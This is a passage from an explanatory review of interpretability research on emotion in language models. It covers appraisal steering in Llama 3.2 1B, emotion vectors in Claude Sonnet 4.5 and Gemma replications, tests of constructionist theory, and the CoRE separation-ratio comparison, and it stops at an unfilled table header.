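Steering with $v_a$ itself would change several appraisals at once, because the vectors overlap. The researchers therefore removed from each vector the part it shares with the others. They put the other appraisal vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and calculated

$P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$

$z_a = (I - P)\,v_a$

Multiplying $v_a$ by $P$ gives the combination of the other vectors closest to $v_a$. The identity matrix $I$ leaves $v_a$ unchanged, so $z_a$ is $v_a$ minus that combination. The researchers then scaled $z_a$ to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\beta$ and added it to the activation.

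In a two-dimensional example, the vector for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the vector for other-agency is (0.6, 0.8). The part of the other-agency vector that lies along the pleasantness vector is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves the unique part, (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. With $\beta = 2$, the researcher adds (0, 2) to the activation. The reading for pleasantness changes by (1, 0) · (0, 2) = 0, and the reading for other-agency changes by (0.6, 0.8) · (0, 2) = 1.6. Adding twice the original other-agency vector, (1.2, 1.6), would have raised other-agency by 2 but also pleasantness by 1.2, so the researcher could not tell which of the two had changed the answer.

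The method works poorly when two appraisals nearly duplicate each other. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the unique part has length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is 0.8 in the example. Crowd-enVENT has separate ratings for pleasantness and unpleasantness. If their vectors had a similarity of −0.95, the unique part would have a length of only 0.31, and it would represent the odd idea of making an event more pleasant without making it any less unpleasant.

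### How the emotion labels changed

Tak and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B at each layer with strengths of 1, 2 and 4. The effects grew with steering strength and fitted appraisal theory best at layers 9 to 11. The table gives the results for these layers.

| Pleasantness | Other-agency | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | – | Joy, pride |
| Lowered | – | Sadness, guilt, anger |
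| – | Raised | Anger |
| – | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy left |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger left |

The study's appendix reports that pride replaced joy when the researchers raised pleasantness and lowered other-agency. The main text says that combining the two appraisals produced pride and no joy, but it omits the direction of the second change, so it seems to contradict the chart's caption, which says that raising both produced joy. Appraisal theory predicts pride when other-agency is lowered, because a good outcome that nobody else brought about is likely to be one's own achievement. It predicts gratitude for a good outcome that someone else caused. Gratitude was not among the 13 labels, and joy is a reasonable substitute.

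Changing predictability also had sensible effects. When the researchers made pleasant events less predictable, answers shifted from pride to surprise. Unpredictability also made fear more common relative to anger.

The increase in guilt fits less well. If self-agency was among the vectors the researchers projected out, lowering other-agency left the writer's own responsibility unchanged. An unpleasant event for which nobody has become more responsible should lead to sadness rather than guilt. The model may represent responsibility as a single scale from oneself to others, or the vector may encode more than the appraisal it is named after.

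The study measured only the choice of a single word, so it doesn't show how steering affects longer text. The preprint's abstract referred to shaping "emotional text generation", which the version in the 2025 conference proceedings replaced with the more accurate "control emotion inference". A forced choice can also hide damage, because a badly disrupted model still has to give one of the 13 labels. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the condition agreed that steering along a line from joy to anger changed the tone of free text in the intended direction. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity, and a test that recorded only labels would have counted both as successes.

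### Why steering works in the middle layers

Raising or lowering an appraisal in the early layers had effects that made no psychological sense, such as an unexpected fall in joy and pride. In the late layers, where appraisals are easy to read, changing them did almost nothing. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the last of the 28 layers was the best for reading an emotion in text. Adding a joy vector there raised the joy in the model's answers by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a random vector did. Adding it at four layers between 10 and 22 raised joy by 0.55, while random vectors lowered it by 0.10.

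Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold difference, but they are comparing four layers with one. Layer 18 alone had an effect of 0.15, about seven times that of the last layer, and with only 30 prompts even this was not clearly above zero. The pattern across models is more convincing. The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100%. Layer 9 of 16, at 56%, falls within the steering range. Steering probably works best there because the signal is already stable but the output word is not yet fixed.

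Where emotions appear in a model also depends on whether the prompt asks about them. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes for six emotions on five models, including Llama 3.2 1B, and four collections of text, including crowd-enVENT. When Llama 3.2 1B only read the crowd-enVENT accounts, probe accuracy levelled off at about 70% by the seventh layer. When the prompt asked for the emotion, accuracy was lower at first but reached 77% at the tenth layer. Some of the activity around layer 10 may therefore be the model preparing to answer. The difference was much larger for Twitter posts, where accuracy in the later layers was about 55% without the question and 80% with it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model registers Ben's sadness when nobody has asked about it can't assume that probes trained on question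 prompts will work.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also repeated the patching and could not confirm the special role of the attention units. Copying the output of attention or feed-forward units rarely changed the model's answer, even when done across five layers at once. Only copying the whole activation worked well. They conclude that information about emotions is spread over many layers. The levelling off in the middle layers has therefore held up better than the claim that a few attention units there mainly determine the answer.

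In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) find the strongest effects even later in the network. They used sparse autoencoders to study seven Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 12 billion weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a list of thousands, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers found about 250 features per model that mattered for one of six emotions. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the earliest of these features changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while switching off those in the final layers changed up to about 80%.

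Removing an emotion signal in a late layer nearly always appears to do more damage than removing it early, whichever layer first computed the emotion. After an early removal, later layers can rebuild the signal from the story or from features the researcher missed, but no layers remain to do this after the last one. A larger effect in late layers is therefore compatible with a critical stage in the middle.

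### Do appraisals cause the answer or only accompany it?

Tak and colleagues grant that appraisal and emotion may only be correlated, or that emotion may influence appraisal. Their steering results show that the vectors can change the model's answer. To show that appraisals play a causal role, the vectors must also represent appraisals, and the evidence that they do is much weaker.

The main problem is that the projection removes the other appraisals from a vector but not the emotions. In the accounts, other-agency is high for anger and low for guilt, so a probe could predict the ratings fairly well just by detecting which emotion the account suggests. Its vector would then be partly an anger vector. If the similarity between the two were 0.3, for example, steering with a strength of 4 would add 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units of anger directly. The researchers attribute the failure of steering in late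 layers to appraisal and emotion vectors being at right angles there. This implies that steering works in the middle layers because the vectors overlap, which makes it more plausible that the appraisal vector is simply adding some of the emotion.

A first control is to shuffle the ratings across all accounts. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers in each activation, so a probe trained on a few thousand accounts has enough weights to fit even meaningless ratings closely. A probe trained on shuffled ratings should fail on new accounts, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the procedure. A more revealing control shuffles the ratings only among accounts with the same emotion. This keeps the average rating for each emotion but scrambles the differences between accounts that share one. A real responsibility probe should detect those differences, for example between anger at a thief and anger at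 a broken printer. If the probe trained on these shuffled ratings predicts the true ratings of new accounts as well as the original did, the original had only learned which emotion goes with which appraisal.

Steering also needs a comparison with random directions, which Tak and colleagues don't report, because a result that matches the theory's prediction can still be within the range of chance. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built a pleasantness direction from the emotion vectors of two small Qwen models and measured how far it moved the models' judgements of tweets towards "positive". In the smaller model, at the highest strength, it moved the judgement by 0.11 in the expected direction, but the strongest of 50 random directions moved it by 0.19. After they removed the pattern that accounts for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts,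 the same pleasantness direction moved the judgement by 0.39, clearly more than any random one.

A random control must also change the activations as much as the intervention being tested. When Khan and colleagues removed everything along the emotion directions, the smaller model's accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random directions. But removing the emotion directions had changed the activations about six times as much. When the changes were equally large, the difference shrank to 2.4 points, and on sentences from film reviews no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The sizes are easy to match in the appraisal experiment because its vectors all have length 1.

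The answer may also change because the vector makes a particular word more likely. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which reports experiments on models with 8 to 14 billion weights, argues that emotion vectors change behaviour through the probabilities of individual words. This is an obvious worry in the appraisal study, where the answer is one word. The researcher could randomly reassign the 13 emotions to letters for each account and ask the model for the letter. A vector that only made the word "anger" more likely would then have no consistent effect on the answer.

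The next step is to remove the emotion vectors from the appraisal vector, as was done with the other appraisals, and steer again. If raising other-agency still turns guilt into anger, the overlap with the emotion vectors did not cause the effect. If the effect disappears, the result is harder to interpret. The model could represent anger partly as unpleasantness plus someone else's responsibility, in which case removing the anger vector would also remove some of the appraisal.

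Reverse steering tests the direction of the influence. The researcher adds the anger vector in the middle layers and asks the model how responsible the other person was, instead of asking for the emotion. If appraisals lead to emotions but not the reverse, this rating should hardly move, while adding the other-agency vector should still change the emotion. A two-way effect would be plausible, since people also infer appraisals from emotions, as they did in the stories about Amy. But it would mean the model has learned an association that works in both directions rather than the causal order appraisal theory describes.

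The most direct test adapts a method that Shu and colleagues used on emotion features in neighbouring layers. They switched off the features in one layer, restored those in the next to their original values and measured how much of the emotion's score came back:

$R = \dfrac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{removed}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{removed}}}$

For fear, $R$ was between 73% and 105%, so the later features carried most or all of the effect of the earlier ones. A researcher could instead remove the responsibility signal at one layer and restore the anger signal at the next. Suppose the score for "anger" is 8 in the intact model, 4 without the responsibility signal and 7 after the anger signal is restored. Then $R = (7 - 4)/(8 - 4) = 0.75$, so responsibility affects the answer mostly through the anger signal. Removing the anger signal first and then restoring the responsibility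 signal should recover very little of the score. If removing the responsibility signal leaves the score at 8, the model was not using it.

Until someone runs such controls, the best interpretation is that Llama 3.2 1B contains directions that are related to appraisals and can change which emotion it names. We don't know whether it evaluates responsibility first and derives the emotion from that.

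Even if a model passed every control, that would show only that it uses appraisals to infer how the writer feels, which constructionists could also accept. To distinguish appraisal theory from constructionism, a researcher could make the same change to one appraisal dimension across many different stories. Constructionists would expect the effect to depend on context, even when probes detect no difference in the other appraisals.

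### The missing replication in larger models

All of the appraisal steering comes from a model with about a billion weights. *Too Categorical to be Human*, whose survey of earlier research includes work from 2026, cites only Tak and colleagues for interventions on internal appraisals. The newer studies with larger models or better controls concern emotions, valence or sentiment. For example, Anthropic steered the far larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors. Sun and colleagues changed appraisals in large models by giving the model a different explanation to read, but a new text can affect an emotion in many ways besides the intended appraisal.

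Model size could change the result in either direction. A larger model might represent responsibility more cleanly, so that the responsibility vector overlaps less with the anger vector. It might also recognise typical stories so well that it infers the emotion directly and works out responsibility only when asked. Small models can be weak at rating responsibility, as Llama 3.1 8B was in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories.

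A replication could use Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B, which were among the original ten models and have publicly available sparse autoencoders for every layer. The band that Wang and colleagues found corresponds roughly to layers 15 to 24 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so reusing "layer 9" would be a mistake. The eight versions of the bread story would make better test material than recalled events, because in them responsibility varies independently of the outcome. The researcher could then copy only the part of the activation that lies along the responsibility vector from a version in which Tom moves the stall to one in which Priya does. This replaces an arbitrary strength $\beta$ with a value the model produced. If the answer changes from guilt to anger while the reading for pleasantness stays the same, that would be much stronger evidence than any so far that a model uses an appraisal to infer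 an emotion.

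## Testing the constructionist account with valence, arousal and learned concepts

Constructionists can accept that a model uses blame to infer anger, so a test of their theory has to start from their three general claims about emotions, which are easy to confuse. The first is that every emotion rests on core affect, the simple feeling of valence and arousal. The second is that people learn categories such as anger and guilt through language and culture. The third is that an emotion arises when the brain applies one of these categories to sensations from the body.

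The constructionist claims about core affect (valence and arousal), learned emotion concepts and bodily sensation each need separate evidence. Someone could think that valence and arousal underlie every emotion and still believe that anger is an inborn category. Language models provide the most evidence about learning, since they learn only from text. They provide less about core affect and almost none about bodily sensation.

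### How Anthropic built 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, mapped 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as "afraid" and "worthless". For each emotion, Claude itself wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through other means, such as behaviour, dialogue, thoughts and physical sensations.

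The researchers then ran the model on every story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$v_e = \bar h_e - \dfrac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as Claude's way of writing fiction. The topics largely cancel out too, because the stories for every emotion cover the same 100. Finally, the researchers found the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral conversations, enough to account for half of the variation, and removed these patterns from the emotion vectors. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

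Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. It uses no information about what the vectors mean. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones. In an earlier study, people had rated 45 of the 171 words for valence and arousal. The first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

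The two components together account for about 41% of the variation among the vectors, so valence and arousal leave more than half of the differences between emotions unexplained, as constructionists would expect.

### The same map in other models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure in September with Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model that has been through pretraining but not post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories to the same instructions, so the main change was the model being tested. The first component correlated with valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67. Only 45 words had ratings, so the 95% interval for valence is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85, and includes Anthropic's figure.

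The arousal figure is almost identical to Anthropic's, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it failed a stability test. When the analysis used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43. The correlation also varied with depth and sometimes changed sign in layers before the 27th.

The number of emotions probably explains an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, which built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled Reddit comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence but only 0.54 with arousal. A weighted combination of several components reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These higher figures should be treated with some caution, because each component added to a regression on 27 emotions improves the fit, even if it is unrelated to arousal.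 In a harder test, the researchers applied their two axes to 44,728 single English words that people had rated, and the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which an isolated word doesn't have.

In October, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the comparison to six Gemma 2 models, the base and post-trained versions at each of three sizes.

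| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, September | Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, October | Six Gemma 2 models | 171 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Each figure is for a single component. The last row is not quite comparable with the others because it uses the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words instead of human ratings.

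Valence is clearly more dependable than arousal, whose correlations vary with the layer and the stories used. In the smallest base model, reading the activations one layer later raised the arousal correlation from 0.50 to 0.66. Hollowell cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the best arousal correlations were around 0.2 with one collection of stories and above 0.4 with another.

Valence and arousal are not fully independent. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* compared the arrangement of emotions in two models with human ratings and found a significant match in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. The emotions formed a V rather than a circle. Neutral was at the point, and strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions were both high in arousal. Some psychologists now describe human emotions as having this shape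 too.

### Is the map evidence of core affect?

The map is good evidence that these models represent how pleasant an emotion is, and reasonable evidence that they represent how activated it is. But core affect is a momentary feeling, whereas the map shows how similar emotion concepts are. The human ratings are also of words, so the comparison doesn't involve anyone's core affect.

Another mismatch is that people always have some core affect of their own, while the vectors in Claude track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is about to process or write, which may be a user's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of each speaker's emotional state and didn't find a convincing one, although they note that their methods could have missed it.

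The weakness of arousal in the models counts less against constructionism than it may seem. In a study described below, 61 people judged how similar 27 emotion words were. Their judgements reflected valence, several appraisals and resemblance to facial expressions, but not arousal. If arousal plays so small a part in how people compare emotion concepts, a model's concepts could closely resemble people's and still reflect arousal only weakly.

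### Learning emotion concepts from text alone

Basic-emotion theorists think people have emotions first and use words to report them, while constructionists think words help to form the emotion categories. In *The role of language in emotion*, Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015) call language the "glue" of emotion concepts. If constructionists are right, someone who could learn only from language should be able to learn a good deal about emotion.

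A language model is in roughly the position of this hypothetical person. In *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023), Li, Su and colleagues, including the constructionist Kristen Lindquist, studied RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in missing words. They used 58,009 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained a prompt, a string of artificial tokens, that made the model answer yes or no to whether a comment expressed that emotion. Accuracy ranged from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude.

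The researchers next had about 200 people rate the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, resemblance to six typical facial expressions, and six appraisals. They gave the model each emotion's prompt without any comment and recorded the values of 36,864 artificial neurons, each a single number in the activations. A neuron matched valence well, for example, if its value differed most between the emotions that people had rated furthest apart in pleasantness. The researchers then set the 4,000 neurons that best matched one attribute to zero and repeated the test.

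For 12 of the 14 attributes, silencing the neurons associated with the attribute reduced accuracy more than silencing 4,000 random neurons did. The exceptions were resemblance to a disgusted face and an appraisal called "self-relativity". The attributes that mattered most in people's similarity judgements also tended to matter most in the model, with an average correlation of 0.47.

The study shows that a system can learn to recognise emotions in text without having had a body or seen a face. The evidence about the attributes is weaker, because random neurons are a poor control. The neurons chosen for an attribute respond differently depending on the emotion in the prompt, and many random neurons may not. Silencing the chosen neurons could therefore damage the model's representation of the emotion named in the prompt, whatever else those neurons represent. A better control would silence neurons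 that vary just as much between emotions but in patterns unrelated to the human ratings. The attributes also come from all three theories, so their success does not favour any one theory. Li and colleagues add that their results cannot show whether emotional feelings depend on language.

Hollowell's September result means that a model can acquire the valence-arousal map from pretraining alone. In the October study, post-training hardly changed the arrangement of emotions. At each model size, the similarities between all pairs of emotions were almost the same in the base and post-trained versions (agreement above 0.99, where 1 is identical). Post-training seems to affect how much a model uses its emotion concepts more than it affects the concepts themselves. In Claude, just before the assistant's replies, it strengthened vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakened "playful" and "enthusiastic".

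Sofroniew and colleagues mention constructionism only briefly. They write that models have learned "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion", which they find "reminiscent in some respects of the theory of constructed emotion". The comparison fits how models acquire emotion concepts but doesn't extend to the rest of the theory, and they acknowledge in the same passage that models have no body.

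### Comparing two languages

If people learn emotion categories from their culture, the categories should differ between cultures. Lindquist and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted photographs of facial expressions into piles. English-speaking Americans made fairly separate piles for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and neutral faces. Herero speakers from the Himba people of Namibia agreed with each other on a different sorting, in which smiling, scowling and frowning faces could go in the same pile.

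In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese inside post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each of 26 emotions, they chose up to ten closely related words in each language and used sparse autoencoders to find the features these words activated. They then used the features to predict people's ratings of about 14,000 English and 11,000 Chinese words.

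Features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, while features associated with neither language's emotion words did much worse. But predictions were less accurate when the researchers trained the predictor on one language and tested it on the other. Arousal was again harder to predict than valence. Wu and colleagues think the pattern may reflect a mixture of universal and cultural influences, and concede that these are difficult to separate.

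The study is a poor test of constructionism, even though its results fit the theory. In one version of the analysis, the English set contained 8,249 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features, so many of the "shared" features may concern word meaning in general. Each model also learned both languages together, probably from many translated texts, and could have merged concepts that monolingual speakers keep separate. A better test would be to train one model only on English and another only on Chinese, then have both models and people in both countries group short stories by emotion. The researcher could then check whether each model's groups are closer to those of people who speak its language.

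### Why a text-only model cannot test the bodily claim

Lindquist and colleagues defend a version of constructionism in which affect is a representation of the body's constantly changing internal state. They compare an emotion to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium nor chlorine has alone. To test this directly, a researcher would have to vary the bodily signal and the available concept separately and see whether the emotion depends on the combination.

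Lindquist and colleagues cite an experiment in which people listened to unpleasant music. Those who had first seen words for fear were more cautious about risks afterwards than those who had seen words for anger or no emotion words. The music supplied the unpleasant feeling and the words supplied the concept, whereas a researcher studying a text-only model can supply only words.

The emotion vectors contain information about the body because the instructions for the stories asked for physical sensations and body language. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 ordinary documents and looked at where 16 vectors for fear-related emotions were most active. The top 20 places for each vector, 320 in total, included only 72 different places. Hollowell concludes that in such extreme cases the vectors behave like "a single racing-heart detector". The model has learned that frightened people's hearts race,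 but it has no heartbeat of its own to interpret.

An experiment can still test whether a model knows how people interpret their sensations. Suppose a character's heart is pounding and her palms are damp. She is about to give a speech in one version, about to meet someone she loves in another, and has just run up four flights of stairs in a third. Asked what she feels, a good model should answer fear, excitement and no particular emotion, respectively. Constructionists predict these answers, but so does everyone else, because it is common knowledge that running up stairs makes the heart pound.

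A language model's lack of a body also affects the learning claim. Lindquist and colleagues hold that emotion concepts consist partly of re-enacted sensations and actions, so a person's concept of sadness includes what it is like to feel heavy and drained. *More than labels* provides some support for this, because the brain regions that carried information about emotion words included ones involved in sensation and movement, even after the researchers controlled for valence and word length. On this view, a language model has at most the verbal part of an emotion concept.

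Other kinds of computer model are better suited to testing the claim about the body. *Simulating Emotions* explicitly models how someone acquires and uses emotion concepts. It relies on active inference, a mathematical version of the predictive brain in Barrett's theory. A researcher could give such a model simulated heartbeats and hormone levels, then remove either the signals or the concepts. However, because its designers build the theory into it, its success would show that the theory is coherent but not that human brains work that way.

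### The objection that models inherit the map from human writing

A sceptic can accept all the correlations and deny that they support constructionism. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models learn about emotions from human writing.
2. Human writing reflects valence and arousal, whatever the true origin of human emotions.
3. A network that learns to predict this writing will pick up the same pattern.
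4. Researchers should therefore expect the valence-arousal map whether or not constructionism is true of people.

The first premise is almost certainly true. Claude wrote Anthropic's stories, but it had also learned from human writing. For the second, Hollowell cites Charles Osgood's research in the 1950s, which found that evaluation and activity, closely related to valence and arousal, were among the main dimensions people use to judge the meaning of words in general. The training text presumably also includes psychology textbooks that describe the map.

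The embedding table provides a way to test the third premise. It contains a fixed list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which a language model looks up before any layer combines information from different words. Hollowell looked up the tokens of all 205,200 stories in Gemma's table and averaged these lists within each story, again from the 50th token, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. An average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same result.

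| Gemma 2 27B, base | Embedding table | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Word choice alone is therefore enough to produce a good part of the valence result, because stories about unpleasant emotions contain more unpleasant words even when the emotions aren't named. Hollowell found much the same in all six Gemma models, with values of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal. The valence values depend on removing the patterns found in neutral conversations. Without this step, they were close to zero in the four smaller models and 0.38 in the two largest.

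The layers still contribute a great deal. The share of the variation in people's ratings that a component explains (the squared correlation) rises from 23% in the table to 52% at layer 31 for valence, and from 3% to 45% for arousal. Hollowell's conclusion that the network has to build arousal itself may be too strong, because the comparison used only the second component. Earlier research that Hollowell cites recovered people's affective ratings from simpler word embeddings, but found only valence among the leading components. Arousal could also be present in Gemma's table, spread over minor components that the layers later combine.

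If the model built its emotion concepts from core affect, valence and arousal should both appear before the specific emotions do. In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" are already close together in the embedding table, where arousal is barely detectable. This is mild evidence against the model building its concepts in that order, though the same doubt about minor components applies.

Agreement between models does not refute the sceptic's view, because different models may have learned from similar text. In the October study, Hollowell fitted a mathematical mapping from one Gemma model to another. The mapping almost always matched an emotion's vector in the first model to the same emotion in the second, even for emotions left out of the fitting. But a comparison that used only word counts, with no model, also picked the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time.

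Models do more than associate words with other words, so the cruder version of the objection is wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and wants more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the rest of the message stayed the same. Claude evidently represented the danger of the dose. But it learned about overdoses from human writing too, so this result doesn't answer the more careful version of the objection.

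Its conclusion is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let $M$ be the match between the model's map and people's ratings, $C$ constructionism and $B$ basic-emotion theory:

$\dfrac{P(C \mid M)}{P(B \mid M)} = \dfrac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid B)} \times \dfrac{P(C)}{P(B)}$

If both theories make the match 95% likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Basic-emotion theorists can also predict the match, because they would expect people with inborn fear and joy to write about fear as unpleasant and joy as pleasant.

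### The constructionist reply

Constructionists can reply that, on their account, people also inherit emotion concepts from language. Children hear adults say "you're just angry because you're tired" and gradually learn what counts as anger. If a model acquires its emotion concepts from people's words, it is doing part of what a child does, so it would be odd to treat this as a flaw in the evidence.

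The reply is right that the models are relevant even though they inherit their emotion concepts. They show that language carries enough information to teach these concepts in some detail, which was not obvious in advance. But a basic-emotion theorist can accept this, because the dispute is about whether learned concepts help to make the emotion, and a model's knowledge of the concepts is compatible with either answer.

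Li and colleagues support constructionism with the example of people blind from birth, who know fairly well which colours resemble each other because they have heard sighted people talk about them. But this doesn't show that sighted people see red because they learned the word. Colour vision depends on inherited cells in the eye, and people who have never seen colour can learn some of its structure from how others talk about it. A model with no emotions could likewise learn the structure of inborn emotions from how people talk about them.

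The model also can't show where emotion categories first came from, because it learns from people who already have them. It learns from far more language than any child hears, but without the physical and social experiences that accompany a child's learning, such as hugs, tantrums and stomach aches. Its success shows that language can be enough to learn the verbal part of a concept, but not that children rely on language in the same way.

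The reply can be tested on predictions that plain inheritance doesn't make. One is that removing an emotion concept leaves only unspecific displeasure, which has some support from research on people. Lindquist and colleagues report that when experimenters made it harder for participants to access the meaning of emotion words, the participants saw scowling, frightened and disgusted faces as merely unpleasant. Li and colleagues' experiment could not show whether a model does the same, because each question concerned a single emotion. In a new version, the researcher could silence the neurons for a concept such as anger and then let the model choose among all 27 labels. If the glue account also describes the model, the model should now confuse anger with fear and sadness but not with joy. If it chooses joy as often as fear or sadness, the intervention has also removed valence or has broken the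 model.

A stronger test would change the language the model learns from. A researcher could train two small models from scratch on the same text, except that one copy would use a single invented word in place of "guilt", "shame" and related words. Both models would then read new stories that contain none of these words, some about a person who regrets a particular act and others about a person who feels worthless as a whole. If the model trained with the single word represents the two kinds of story as more alike than the other model does, the separate words helped to keep the categories apart. If it separates them just as well, the situations described were enough to distinguish them, which fits appraisal theory better. Inheritance alone could not explain a difference between the models, because both would have learned from the same human accounts of guilt and shame.

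## Testing for separate emotion categories against variable instances

Constructionists also expect the instances of an emotion to vary widely. In their view, anger at a thief, at a slow computer and at a friend who forgot a birthday may have little in common. Basic-emotion theorists think one mechanism produces all three, so they expect these instances to be much more like each other than like fear, with a fairly sharp line between anger and fear.

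Separate categories and variable instances differ in degree, so a test has to measure both how much the instances of one emotion vary and how far apart two emotions are. A model may separate violins from cellos as sharply as it separates two emotions, so a sharp boundary would not prove that each emotion has its own mechanism.

### The CoRE scenarios

*Too Categorical to be Human* makes the most direct comparison so far between people and models. Its scenario benchmark, CoRE (Cognitive Representations of Emotions), began with situations that Smith and Ellsworth's participants had described, and GPT-4o expanded the list to 308. Two of eight annotators checked each scenario, and further editing left 270, with 14 to 25 for each of 15 emotions.

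Every scenario comes with 17 questions on appraisals such as pleasantness, effort, control, responsibility and fairness, each rated on an 11-point scale. The researchers had 72 people in the United States rate 30 scenarios each, and kept the data from the 41 who passed the attention checks and answered enough questions. The eight models answered all 4,590 questions (17 for each of the 270 scenarios).

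When people recall events from their own lives, each event has only one rater, so nobody can tell whether two accounts of guilt differ because of the situations or because of the people. In CoRE, several people rated the same situation. The prompts also named the emotion, so the ratings of two guilt scenarios could not differ merely because a rater took one for shame. But naming the emotion means a model can rate the word "guilt" instead of the situation.

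### Distances between and within emotions

The 17 ratings of a scenario make it a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how far apart two clouds are with the Wasserstein-2 distance. If both clouds have $n$ points, this means pairing each point $x_i$ in one with a point $y_{\pi(i)}$ in the other so that the distances are as small as possible:

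$W_2(X, Y) = \sqrt{\min_{\pi} \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2}$

The between-emotion distance is the average $W_2$ over all 105 pairs of emotions. For the within-emotion distance, the researchers split each emotion's cloud into two random halves, measured $W_2$ between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits and all 15 emotions. The separation ratio is the between-emotion distance divided by the within-emotion distance. It is high when the clouds are far apart and each one is compact.

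In this invented example, there are four scenarios per emotion and a single appraisal, someone else's responsibility.

| | Anger | Guilt | Between | Within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| Model | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1.33 | 3.75 |

The best pairing of people's ratings matches 5 with 1, 7 with 3 and so on, with each pair 4 points apart. There are three ways to split their four anger ratings in half. Matched the same way, the halves are 4 points apart for {5, 7} and {9, 11} and 2 points apart for the other two splits, for an average of 2.67. The model's average ratings (8.5 and 3.5) are close to people's (8 and 4), so comparing averages would have missed most of the difference.

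Meaningless labels would give a ratio below 1, because the halves are smaller than the full clouds and smaller samples differ more by chance. A ratio of 1 therefore does not mean that the emotions are indistinguishable.

### Sharper categories in models than in people

All eight models had a higher separation ratio than people. The last two columns show the models' ratios after the procedural changes explained below.

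| | Between | Within | Ratio | Ratio with added noise | Ratio without emotion word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
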